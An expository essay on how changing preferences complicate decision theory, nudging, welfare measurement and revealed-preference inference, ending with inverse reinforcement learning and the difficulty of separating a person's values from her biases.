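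In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that this leaves the rule with little to offer someone struggling to decide. Fernando can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but expects that when he retires he will prefer to commission portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should make the promise, partly because his present self is closer to him than his retired self. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits. If we think she should favour charity because it is the better cause, we can give her later self more weight, and the rule will produce that answer too. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

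The freedom to choose weights also makes it harder to learn anything from what Ana does. If she moves, she may have given her two selves equal weight on the doubled scale, which puts the village at 11. Or she may have given her later self a weight of only a quarter, but expected to feel so strongly about the village that we should multiply that self's original numbers by four, which puts the village at 12.

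The result can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In Pettigrew's example, a man is thinking of adopting a girl called Sophie. At every stage of his life, he assigns a utility of 2 to being her parent and 1 to not adopting, so he should adopt. But he doesn't know whether she is an introvert, and his feelings about each possibility will shift as he gets to know her. If he treats "parent of an introvert" and "parent of an extrovert" as separate outcomes and averages his selves' utilities for each, adopting can have a utility of 0. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes so finely that no further detail would matter to any of his past, present or possible future selves. For Ana, that would mean including things that she doesn't yet care about and may not be able to name.

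### Learning to want less

The village might have little company and no music, and Ana's village self might have arrived at her 9 only because she stopped wanting either after a few lonely winters. Her preferences would then be adaptive, meaning fitted to what she could get. Bykvist's rule counts such a 9 in full, and Pettigrew's counts it in proportion to its weight. Under either rule, a place can become a better choice for Ana because living there would lead her to expect less.

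As Strohmaier and Messerli explain, Elster thinks that an adaptive change isn't rational when it happens through a process the person doesn't intend, but can be rational when she sets out to change her own character. Ana might move to the village because she wants to learn to live with less noise and fewer distractions. Or she might move for the garden and lose her interest in music without noticing. She could end up with the same preferences either way, so we can't tell which has happened from what she wants or chooses afterwards. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has argued, however, that an adaptive change can be rational even if nobody intended it.

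Bykvist assumes that the preferences in his theory have already passed a test for rationality, autonomy and authenticity. If adaptive preferences fail that test, we can ignore them. But suppose Ana has lived contentedly in the village for twenty years. An official who dismissed her contentment because it grew out of a lack of options would have to judge her life by wants she no longer has. It seems better to treat her adapted preferences as evidence of how she feels about her life, but as poor evidence that the village offered her enough.

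### Approval after the fact

The problem becomes more serious when someone else brings about the change. A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people's choices without removing any option or making it much more costly. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein 2017) gives easy examples, such as a man with heart disease who wants to take his medicine but tends to forget, and is glad when his doctor sends reminders.

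The test is much less helpful when the nudge creates the preference. In another of Sunstein's examples, Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it to the alternatives, but she would have preferred the expensive plan with generous cover if she had started in that one. Thomas isn't sure whether to have a risky operation, and will agree with whatever his doctor advises. Both will approve of the result whichever option they are nudged towards.

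Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the worry to life-changing experiences. People may be happy with their choices either way, so their later judgement doesn't determine which choice an official should encourage. Sunstein thinks the test still rules out some nudges, since people sometimes dislike how a nudge has turned out for them. But he accepts that a nudge can also pass by changing people's preferences, which he doesn't find entirely comforting. He recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. He thinks we have to decide between Mary's two plans by asking directly which would be better for her welfare. Paul and Sunstein likewise suggest that standards of welfare might settle some of these cases, although they acknowledge serious doubts about whether we can compare such different lives.

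Requiring approval both before and after the nudge would be an improvement, but Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that it isn't enough. Suppose that a childless man values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. If he adopts a child, he will value them at 12 and 8. He would approve of a nudge towards adoption both before and after it, but it would take him from a life he valued at 120 to one he valued at 12. His preferences satisfy Dominance, and they show why Bykvist rejected it.

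Pettigrew would replace the man's preferences at each time with his weighted averages. If the man gives his present self three-quarters of the weight and his future self a quarter, parenthood scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99. Childlessness scores 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. That seems right, although the answer again depends on the weights. If he gave his future self less than 2/29 of the weight, the nudge would pass on his averages before adopting.

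The new test gives a more surprising result for a man who now values remaining childless at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 if he adopted. With the same weights, parenthood scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38 against 12 for remaining childless, and his averages after adopting favour it too, so Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge him to adopt. Yet Pettigrew had introduced this case to show that Thaler and Sunstein's test was too permissive, because it allowed a government to push someone towards an end he didn't have and then rely on his having acquired it.

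Before the man adopts, parenthood comes out ahead if he gives his later self a weight of just over 1/30. If adopting would make him value parenthood at 1,208 instead of 128, a weight of just over 1/300 would be enough. So the more strongly an influence makes people value what it promotes, the more easily it passes Pettigrew's test, unless people are allowed to give a future self less weight because of how someone else produced it.

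## What experiments and surveys show when circumstances differ

Bykvist's and Pettigrew's rules depend on how a person would feel in each life open to her, and in their examples they supply the numbers themselves. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure such differences by studying people who are ill or well, hungry or full, about to choose or looking back on a choice. They usually find that answers and choices vary with circumstances. It is harder to show that people's wants have changed, because illness or hunger can also affect what they can do, what they notice and how they answer questions.

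### Whether money is worth more or less to the sick

Mr Smith's bets could not show whether money would matter less to him as a widower, and it is similarly hard to tell how illness changes the value of money. When someone buys health insurance, she moves money from years when she is well to years when she is ill. How much she should move depends on the marginal utility of consumption, which is what a little extra spending would add to her well-being when she is well and when she is ill. Illness could lower it by making travel less enjoyable. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo point out in *Approaches to Estimating the Health State Dependence of the Utility Function* that illness could also raise it, because a sick person has more use for prepared meals and help at home. The amount of insurance people buy doesn't show which is true, because someone who buys a lot may expect to need money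 more when she is ill, or she may just dislike risk.

In *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013) used people's reports of their own happiness from the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews the same older Americans every two years. They looked at whether the difference in happiness between richer and poorer people narrows as their health gets worse, which would suggest that money does less for the sick. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of chronic diseases lowers the marginal utility of consumption by 10 to 25 per cent, compared with someone who has none.

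Kools (2018), in *Essays on wealth, health, and data collection*, suggests as an alternative explanation that richer people tend to live further from family and friends, so an illness that stops them travelling may leave them lonelier. The difference in happiness between richer and poorer people would then narrow even if money remained just as useful.

Another problem is that the result can depend on the scale used to measure happiness. If a poor person and a rich person score 4 and 9 when they are well, and 1 and 4 when they are ill, the difference between them falls from 5 to 3. If we take the square roots of these scores, they become 2 and 3 in health, and 1 and 2 in illness, so the difference stays at 1. Finkelstein and colleagues got similar results under a wide range of assumptions, but any estimate of this kind has to assume something about which differences in happiness are equal.

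In a joint chapter, Kools and Marike Knoef followed 10,943 people in fifteen European countries, all aged 65 or over and almost all retired, who had said how easily their households could make ends meet. People who developed difficulties with everyday tasks such as dressing or bathing needed 13.3 per cent more income to give the same answer as before, with a margin of error from about 4 to 22 per cent. Kools concludes that extra money is worth more to people in bad health. Medical bills could also explain the result. When Kools took them into account, using the 4,882 people with suitable data, the estimate fell to 8.9 per cent and was no longer clearly different from zero.

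De Donder, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Income Gradients in Health-State Dependence*, examined the same question using later rounds of the same survey, with 17,931 people. They too found that people in bad health needed more income on average, by 2.1 to 18.1 per cent depending on the measure of health. Yet they conclude that extra money is worth less to most people when they are ill, and more only to the richest.

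The disagreement comes from the models. Both assume that bad health multiplies the utility a person gets from spending by some number k, which also multiplies the value of an extra euro. If people need more income to be as well off as before, illness must have lowered this utility. When utility is a positive number, a k below 1 lowers it, but when utility is negative, a k *above* 1 does. Kools uses the formula

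k = μ^(γ − 1),

where μ is the ratio of the incomes needed in bad and good health, and γ measures aversion to risk. With μ = 1.133 and γ = 3, k is 1.28, so an extra euro is worth 28 per cent more in bad health. If γ were below 1, k would be below 1 too. De Donder and colleagues take utility to be the logarithm of spending in euros, which is positive for anyone who spends more than one euro. If they had measured spending in millions of euros, the logarithms would have been negative and their conclusion would have been reversed.

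The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can't use it to determine whether a sick person has more use for money. But both studies show that older Europeans with physical limitations find it harder to live on the same income.

*Fit to consume* (Leive and Sun, 2025) used monthly surveys of 12,742 older people in Singapore between 2015 and 2019 to study how spending changes with health. When someone's health fell by one standard deviation on an index of chronic conditions, their spending on everyday goods and services fell by 10 per cent. Leive and Sun calculate from this that marginal utility is 3.5 per cent higher for each standard deviation of better health. Medical bills do not seem to explain the drop in spending. Singaporeans pay many of these bills from compulsory medical savings accounts, so if the bills had left people with less to spend, those with small balances should have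 cut back most, but those with large balances cut back by similar amounts.

*Old Age Risks, Consumption, and Insurance* (Blundell, Borella and colleagues, 2024) found that in US households over 65, a temporary one-standard-deviation fall in health reduced spending by 2.4 per cent, and by 5.6 per cent in the poorest fifth. The paper attributes 98.3 per cent of the overall reduction to lower marginal utility and only 1.7 per cent to medical costs. This split depends on the paper's model, but it also reports simpler evidence. Households cut both necessities, such as food and heating, and luxuries, such as leisure activities, when their income fell temporarily, but only luxuries when their health did. If illness had reduced spending mainly by making people poorer, they should have cut necessities in both cases.

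These two studies give good evidence that many people benefit less from extra spending while they are ill. They don't show that illness changes people's tastes. In Singapore, spending on restaurants and holidays fell sharply, but a man who can't manage the stairs to a restaurant may want to eat there as much as before. An insurer doesn't need to know whether he has lost the desire or the ability, but anyone trying to learn his preferences does. Similarly, Ana's absence from concerts after her move doesn't show that she has stopped liking them.

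In *Heterogeneity in State-Dependent Utility*, Brown, Goda and McGarry (2016) asked people how they would divide money between a hypothetical future in good health and one with a disability. The answers varied widely, which an average would hide, and the usual personal characteristics, such as age or income, explained little of the variation. People also valued money more in a future with a disability that would stop them working than in one with a disability that would require long-term care. But people may never have had the conditions they were asked about, and may not be good at imagining what they would want in them.

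### Shopping on a cold day

Projection bias is the tendency to overestimate how closely one's future tastes will match one's present ones. In a simple model, a person in state s who has to choose for a future state s′ expects a good c to be worth

(1 − α) u(c, s′) + α u(c, s),

where u(c, s′) is what it will really be worth and α runs from 0 to 1. If α is 0, she predicts correctly, and if it is 1, she assumes that she will always feel as she does now.

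Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested this with snacks. They asked employees of firms in Amsterdam to choose between fruit and junk food that they would receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch, when they were full, and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The snack would also arrive at one of these two times of day. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, who developed the model above, later quoted the percentages who chose junk food:

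| When the snack would arrive | Hungry while choosing | Full while choosing |
|---|---|---|
| At a hungry time of day | 78 | 56 |
| At a full time of day | 42 | 26 |

People did think ahead, since more of them chose junk food for a time when they would be hungry. But being hungry when they chose also raised the share choosing junk food, by 22 percentage points in the first row and 16 in the second. If the effects of current and future hunger are additive, α is a little over a third.

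Choosing a snack a week ahead involves little time or money, so economists have looked for the same mistake in real markets. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied mail orders for cold-weather clothing. They estimate that if the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F lower, the buyer is 3.95 per cent more likely to return the item. The returns are important evidence because if a cold day merely reminded people that they needed a coat, they should have been glad to keep it. However, cold days may attract buyers who are less sure they want a coat and would often return one even if they predicted their tastes well.

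*Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, a study of more than forty million vehicle transactions and four million house sales, found that purchases of convertibles and four-wheel drives depended heavily on the weather that day. Swimming pools and central air conditioning also added more to the price of a house sold in summer. Part of the summer premium could be reasonable, since a buyer in June can start swimming sooner than a buyer in December.

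Outdoor cinema tickets avoid that difficulty, because everyone who buys a ticket for a given night will see the film in the same weather. Buchheim and Kolaska found that advance ticket sales rose and fell with the sunshine at the time of purchase. The weather that day barely predicted the weather on the night of the film, so customers weren't making a sensible forecast. They also argue against the explanation that people bought in good weather for fear the film would sell out. Like the tickets for next Monday's shirts, these tickets fix the date of the outcome, which makes it easier to see that something about the buyer has changed.

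Even here, sunshine might simply have reminded people of outdoor cinema, and someone who buys a ticket because she happens to think of it has not necessarily misjudged what she will enjoy. Calling her choice a bias also assumes that her tastes on the night are the ones that count. *Predicting Hunger* states this assumption for snacks, and few people would disagree, because nobody has a considered opinion that their future self should eat crisps. The assumption is more doubtful for the retired man who wants to go fishing, because his younger self rejects his later wishes on principle.

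The evidence gives Ana a reason to distrust her own forecast. If she now rates life in the village 4 and would come to rate it 9, a projection weight α of one third would lead her to expect about 7.3. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured α for moving house, and tastes for places may be harder to predict than hunger.

### Patients and people who imagine being patients

Health economists assign values to states of health to compare treatments. On the usual scale, full health is 1 and death is 0. In a time trade-off, a person says how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years in the state in question. If she says seven, the state has a value of 0.7. In a standard gamble, she says the highest risk of immediate death she would accept for a cure. If she says 30 per cent, the value is also 0.7. Some researchers instead ask people to rate the state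 by marking a point on a line.

People often value a condition differently when they are living with it than when they are imagining it. The physician Peter Ubel and colleagues, in *Whose quality of life?* (2003), cite an early comparison in which members of the public valued life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where full health is 1, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. A cure that restores full health therefore gains 0.61 for each year of life on the public's figure but only 0.44 on the patients', so an official who uses the patients' figure will give the cure less priority.

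The difference is sometimes smaller, and some studies don't find it. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, reached different conclusions. Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference in 2006. Peeters and Stiggelbout found in 2010 that patients gave higher values in time trade-offs and on marked lines, but not in standard gambles. This dependence on method is a reason not to read any of these numbers as a direct measure of how good a life is. *Health and happiness research topics*, an online essay about improving health measures, argues that present methods greatly underestimate how bad some conditions are and overestimate others.

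Any difference could have several causes. Patients may have changed what they want, as Ana might in the village. They may want the same things as before and have found new ways of getting them. The public may have misunderstood the description, or thought about the moment of falling ill and not the years that follow. Or patients and healthy people may mean different things by "good health".

Jason Riis and colleagues tried to separate some of these explanations in 2005. They gave handheld devices to dialysis patients and to healthy people of similar age and background, and prompted them to record their moods over a week. The patients' moods were roughly as good as the healthy group's, but the healthy group expected dialysis to make them much less happy. This suggests that healthy people misjudge how they would feel, and that patients aren't merely using words differently. It does not show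 that healthy people are wrong to want so badly to avoid dialysis, because people care about more than their mood. Many patients who say they are happy would still give up years of life to have working kidneys.

People who have lived in two conditions may value one of them differently from people who are still in it. Dylan Smith and colleagues studied people with a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to a bag outside the body, and people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. They may have remembered it as worse than it was, or the current patients may have persuaded themselves that it was better than it is. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since not everyone can have the operation reversed. But the result counts against Pettigrew's hope that a later self who remembers both lives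 can put them on a common scale.

### Whether choosing something makes people like it

Making a choice changes a person's circumstances, if only because she has now chosen one thing and turned down another. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods such as toasters. He then let each of them choose one of two items to keep, and asked for new ratings. On average, the women rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, especially when their first ratings of the two had been close. Brehm attributed the change to cognitive dissonance. In his account, giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, and people reduce the discomfort by deciding that it was less attractive than they had thought.

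Psychologists repeated this design for half a century. Then, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that it would produce the same result even if nobody's tastes ever changed. Their argument goes like this:

1. A rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes a thing. Two items with the same rating may really differ.
2. When the person chooses between them, she tends to take the one she really likes more. The choice therefore gives new information about her tastes, which the first ratings had missed.
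3. When she rates the items again, the errors in the first ratings are unlikely to recur. The item she likes more will tend to get a higher rating than before, and the other a lower one.
4. Since she mostly chose the item she likes more, the chosen item seems to have gone up and the rejected one down.

For example, a woman's true liking might be 6 for a mug and 4 for a pen, with each of her ratings equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. An experimenter who wants a close choice picks pairs with equal ratings, and the woman rates these two items equally only when she gives both a 5.

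| Item | True liking | First rating | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, which she chooses | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Pen, which she rejects | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The ratings have moved apart by two points, although she likes both items exactly as much as she did at the start.

The remedy is to add a group who rate the items twice and then choose. Their choice can't have affected the ratings, because it comes after both. In the example, this group's ratings would also move apart by two points. Chen and Risen included such a group and found that its ratings did move apart. So when people choose after the first rating and before the second, only the extra movement in their ratings can be an effect of choosing.

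Later experiments with this control still found an effect. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled them in a 2021 meta-analysis, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, and estimated the effect at about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Chen and Risen were right about the design, but it seems that choosing can change what people like, as Brehm thought.

The control does not rule out the possibility that choosing between two similar things makes people think harder about them and discover what they liked all along. Tali Sharot and colleagues addressed this in 2010 by making the choice blind. They told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to read, and asked them to pick one. No names appeared, so the choice could not reveal a preference or help anyone discover one. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the places they believed they had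 chosen, but not to places a computer had chosen for them.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from this literature that choosing changes preferences mostly when they were weak or uncertain to begin with. This limits the problem for the method of revealed preference. If someone clearly prefers tea to coffee, making her choose is unlikely to alter her ranking. But if she is nearly indifferent, the choice may help create the preference that an observer infers from it, and offering her the same choice again won't show what she preferred at first. For the same reason, Ana's satisfaction with the cottage a month after choosing it in a near tie with the flat is poor evidence that she chose correctly.

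### The same kidney patients a few days later

Chen and Risen's point about noisy ratings applies to any attempt to show that people have changed their minds. A person who answers the same question differently the second time may have reconsidered, or may have been tired. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to tell a change of mind from noise in moral choices, because developers increasingly train AI systems on such choices.

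In one study, participants saw pairs of imaginary patients who needed a kidney and were asked which should get the only one available. The descriptions gave eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and sessions were about two days apart. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the position of the patients shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

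For each of the six repeated pairs, Keswani and colleagues measured how often each person departed from her most frequent choice. The average ranged from 6 to 20 per cent across the pairs. It was lowest when one patient was ahead on seven of the eight facts and higher when the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced. People who seemed to take many facts into account also departed from their usual choice more often. If someone departs from her usual answer at random 20 per cent of the time, any two of her answers to the same question will differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

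These numbers alone do not separate change from noise. A person whose views shift halfway through and a person who sometimes clicks carelessly can have the same score. So the researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, which estimates how much weight she gave to each fact. They then compared the models from different sessions by how often they picked the same patient from 10,000 random pairs, using the measure

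(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A person who wavers on particular pairs but whose models agree is probably applying a steady set of values unsteadily. If her models disagree, her values may have changed. Dividing people at the median on each measure gave four groups:

| | Models agree across sessions | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
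| Unsteady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The two groups with steady answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or got tired and taken shortcuts. The people in the bottom right corner changed the weights they gave to different facts a good deal from session to session, which could reflect a real change of view. But they answered faster than the group beside them, which suggests they thought less.

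Results for this group also call for caution because sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, and careless answers make the estimates worse. Two models of the same careless person can therefore disagree even if her values have not changed. This may partly explain why the two measures are so closely correlated (0.65).

Trends over time give better evidence of change. If a person's answers are only noise around fixed values, a model trained on one session should predict her later answers equally badly no matter how much later she gives them. For the 153 people whose answers and models were both unsteady, prediction errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. Across everyone in the study, agreement between models also declined slightly as the gap between sessions grew. Something was therefore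 changing over time, but the cause could have been growing boredom rather than moral reflection.

Keswani and colleagues accept that they can't tell from choices alone why a particular person changed, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. Their participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions over a couple of weeks at most, so we can infer little from the study about how far doctors' views would shift over a career. But even in that short time, many participants gave answers on different days that no single ranking of the patients could fit, although none of them had moved house, fallen ill or had to live with a decision.

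## Inferring values from the choices of an agent that changes

Keswani and colleagues could spot conflicting answers because they showed people the same six pairs of patients several times. Shoppers rarely face the same options twice, since prices and incomes keep changing. Economists can still test whether ordinary purchases fit a single stable preference ordering, but the test can't detect anything if the shopper's tastes may change as freely as prices do.

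### Two months of concerts and books

Suppose Ana buys only concert tickets and books, and spends £90 in each of two months.

| Month | Concert ticket | Book | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | £20 | £10 | 4 concerts, 1 book | £90 | £60 |
| April | £10 | £20 | 1 concert, 4 books | £90 | £60 |

In each month she could have bought the other month's basket and had £30 left to spend on more of the same. If she always likes to have more, her choice in March implies that she strictly prefers March's basket, and her choice in April implies that she strictly prefers April's, but no ordering can rank each basket above the other.

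The general test covers any number of purchases. A basket x is directly revealed preferred to y if a shopper bought x when y cost no more. If x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is revealed preferred to z, and the same holds for longer chains. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference, if x is revealed preferred to y, she never buys y when x would have cost strictly less. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) states Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, which makes the axiom useful: a continuous utility function that rises with every good can account for someone's purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy the axiom. According to a survey, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a computer can easily check whether they do. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* (2015) draws an arrow from each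 basket to every basket it is revealed preferred to, so a shopper fails if the arrows form a cycle, the smallest of which has two baskets, as in Ana's case.

Many purchases do not test the axiom. If Ana had bought the four books in March and the four concerts in April, she would have spent £60 each month, and the other basket would have cost £90 that month. She would have satisfied the axiom, but only because neither purchase shows how she ranks the two baskets.

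### Tastes that may change between purchases

Now suppose that Ana moved to the village at the end of March. An observer could remove the conflict by saying that she had one ordering in March and another in April. A single purchase can't break the axiom, because a basket can't cost less than itself. By Afriat's theorem, he can therefore fit a separate utility function to each month's purchase, however many months he watches. The triviality objection applies here too, because he can posit new tastes for every date just as he could posit a new option for every menu.

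The observer has to limit how tastes may change, because otherwise any choices would fit his model. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) studies people who plan one thing and later do another. When the options are not baskets of goods with prices, its theory can be tested only if the observer sees the person make several choices. An experimenter can arrange that, but a household survey typically records one choice per person in each period.

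A restriction can also connect choices that have no option in common. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) discusses people who rank streams of fruit, such as an apple today and a pear tomorrow. Their preferences are stationary if putting the same fruit at the front of two streams never changes which stream they prefer. For example, a woman might prefer an apple followed by stream x to an apple followed by stream y, but prefer a banana followed by y to a banana followed by x. An ordering of these four streams can fit both choices, but a stationary one can't, because it would have to rank x above y and y above x. Her choices don't show why the restriction fails. She may have changed between the two choices, or she may not want x after a banana.

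Habit models let the past affect tastes, but always in the same way. Let c be this month's basket and h the number of concerts Ana went to last month. Her utility is u(c, h), where h can vary but the function u does not. Her purchases in any two months with the same h must therefore satisfy the generalised axiom together. Ana went to four concerts in March, so h is 4 in April. If she also went to four in February, h is 4 in both March and April, and her purchases in those months refute the model. If she went to none in February, h differs between the two months and her purchases are consistent with the model, which then describes someone who wants concerts after a month without them and tires of them after a month with many.

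Months with exactly the same past are rare, so the observer may also want to assume that Ana foresees how her habits will develop and plans all her months together. One function then has to explain every purchase, which makes the model much easier to refute. But if she underestimates how much her tastes will change, as people did in the experiments on hunger, she may fail this test although her habits follow the model exactly. And even a perfect fit doesn't show whether the habit is good for her, for the reason Broome gave in the case of whisky.

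### What people rule out for their later selves

In their 2005 theory of changing tastes, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed how an observer can learn about a change in a person's tastes before it happens. The observer looks at how she chooses between menus from which she will pick an option later.

Suppose Ana is about to spend a year in the village. At present she would rather return to the city afterwards than stay. She can sign a contract that makes her return, sign one that makes her stay, or leave the decision until the end of the year. In the theory, she values a menu by finding the option she expects her later self to pick and ranking that option by her present tastes. There are two possibilities:

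- If {return, stay} is as good to her as {return}, she expects still to want to return.
- If {return, stay} is only as good to her as {stay}, she expects to want to stay. She would pay now to remove that option.

Ana's choices in a single afternoon can therefore reveal both her present ranking and the change she expects in it. Her choices could also contradict the theory. If someone's later self will pick one definite option from each menu, combining two menus must give a menu exactly as good as one of them. Ana would break this rule if she preferred {return, stay} to either contract, as she might if she didn't know what she would want and hoped to find out.

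She would also break it if {return, stay} fell strictly between the two contracts. Gul and Pesendorfer had already explained that pattern in 2001 with a theory of temptation. It gives a menu A the value

W(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the options in A, u measures how good an option is apart from temptation, and v measures how tempting it is. For example, let returning have u = 10 and v = 0, and let staying have u = 4 and v = 3. The contract to return is then worth 10 and the contract to stay is worth 4. With both options open, Ana returns, because 10 is more than 4 + 3, but resisting temptation costs her 3, so the menu is worth 7. She would pay to remove an option that she doesn't expect to take.

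A person's choice of menus reveals only the changes she expects. Someone who wrongly thinks her tastes will stay the same has no reason to restrict her later options, so she looks just like someone whose tastes really will stay the same. A person may also remove an option for reasons other than an expected change in taste. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) models people who care about what they give up when they choose. In one example, a man who has to divide money with a stranger would be proud to choose a fair division over a selfish one. If he could also choose a division that gave both of them more, he would, but the choice would be so obvious that he might no longer feel proud. He could then be better off without the best division on his menu, although his tastes never change. Ana might likewise sign the contract to return because she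 hates having to decide, so the observer needs evidence about her reasons.

### When choices both reveal tastes and alter them

Economists who study many people at once usually treat choice as partly random because they can't see each person's tastes. In a dynamic random utility model, people's hidden tastes may change over time, but their choices don't affect how. If an investor bought risky shares last month, the model predicts that she will probably buy them again, because last month's purchase is evidence that she tolerates risk.

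Pramanik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, adds a second way for the past to matter. The trading record yields an estimate of how investors' tastes are distributed, and this estimate affects how attractive risky shares seem or how tastes later develop. A run of risky purchases therefore shows that investors are bold and also makes them bolder. Chen and Risen had to separate the same two effects when they asked whether choosing a mug makes someone like it more.

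Pramanik proves, under some technical assumptions, that if this feedback affects what people choose, no dynamic random utility model can reproduce the full pattern of choices. Pramanik also proves that the choices determine how people in each hidden state rank the options and how the distribution of hidden states changes over time. They don't determine the underlying equations, because different equations can produce the same rankings and changes. For instance, if a rise in the estimate adds the same amount to the utility of every option, nobody chooses differently.

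These results require unusual data. To isolate the effect of the estimate on current choices, we have to compare what people with the same mix of tastes would choose under two different estimates. Pramanik calls such comparisons counterfactual. In his model, the estimate always matches the actual mix of tastes given the public record, so the market never shows the same mix with two estimates. An observer who has only the trading record therefore can't be sure of separating the two effects. An experimenter might approximate the comparison by showing randomly chosen groups of investors different summaries of the same market.

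### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they want a machine to learn what a person wants by watching her. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an observed policy and infers the rewards that would explain it. A machine that only copied the person would repeat her mistakes and might fail in a new setting. A machine that inferred her rewards could do better than she does and adapt to settings she has never encountered.

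*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the main methods for inferring values from choices. The first, from 2000, looked for the rewards under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. A later method, which largely replaced it, assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning they make mistakes but are more likely to take better actions. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(V), where V is its value. An observer can then calculate the difference in value between two actions from how often the person takes each one.

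The method goes wrong if he leaves out a circumstance that matters. Suppose a woman can eat a sandwich or go for a walk during her breaks at work. A sandwich has reward 2 when she is hungry and −2 when she is full, and a walk always has reward 0. The observer sees ten breaks, eight before lunch and two after it, but doesn't record whether she is hungry. She eats on the first eight and walks on the other two. Because she eats four times as often as she walks, he calculates

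r(sandwich) − r(walk) = ln 4 ≈ 1.4

and puts the two walks down to error. A machine that relied on this figure would bring her a sandwich at every break, including all those when she is full. Watching a thousand breaks in the same proportions would only make him more confident of 1.4. If he had seen two breaks before lunch and eight after it, he would have got −1.4.

He can correct this mistake by recording her hunger. But the weather, her mood and what she ate yesterday might matter too, and if he records everything, each break becomes a world state that occurs only once. Some set of rewards will then fit anything she does, which is the triviality objection again. He also can't use those rewards to predict what she will want at the next break, because it will be a new state. So he has to decide which circumstances could matter to her before he can learn anything from her choices.

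### Values and mistakes

Even an observer who records the right circumstances has to know how well the person pursues what she wants. The woman may not care for sandwiches when she is full, or she may want one at every break and keep failing to get one after lunch. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but a machine should help her differently in each.

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R says what she wants, and the planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so p contains all her skill and all her biases. The pair fits her if p(R) is the policy she actually follows. They give three pairs that fit any policy whatever:

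| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| follows her actual policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | she wants nothing |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | she always does what she most wants |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | she always does what she least wants |

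More generally, any reward function can fit the agent's behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every state. Mr Smith's wife had a similar difficulty, since she could infer only the product of probability and utility from his bets.

A natural response is to choose the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this makes matters no better:

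1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can work out her policy by applying the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. We can build each pair in the table by adding a few short instructions to a description of her policy. So these pairs are close to the simplest possible.
3. A sensible account, which separates her wants from her biases, contains more information than the policy and is therefore more complex.
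4. If we take the sensible account and reverse both the rewards and what the planner does with them, we get an account that is almost as simple, in which she wants the opposite.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. The third step is also less secure than the others, because it relies on a judgement about what a sensible account would contain. But the fourth step alone shows that we can't use simplicity to determine whether someone pursues her ends or frustrates them.

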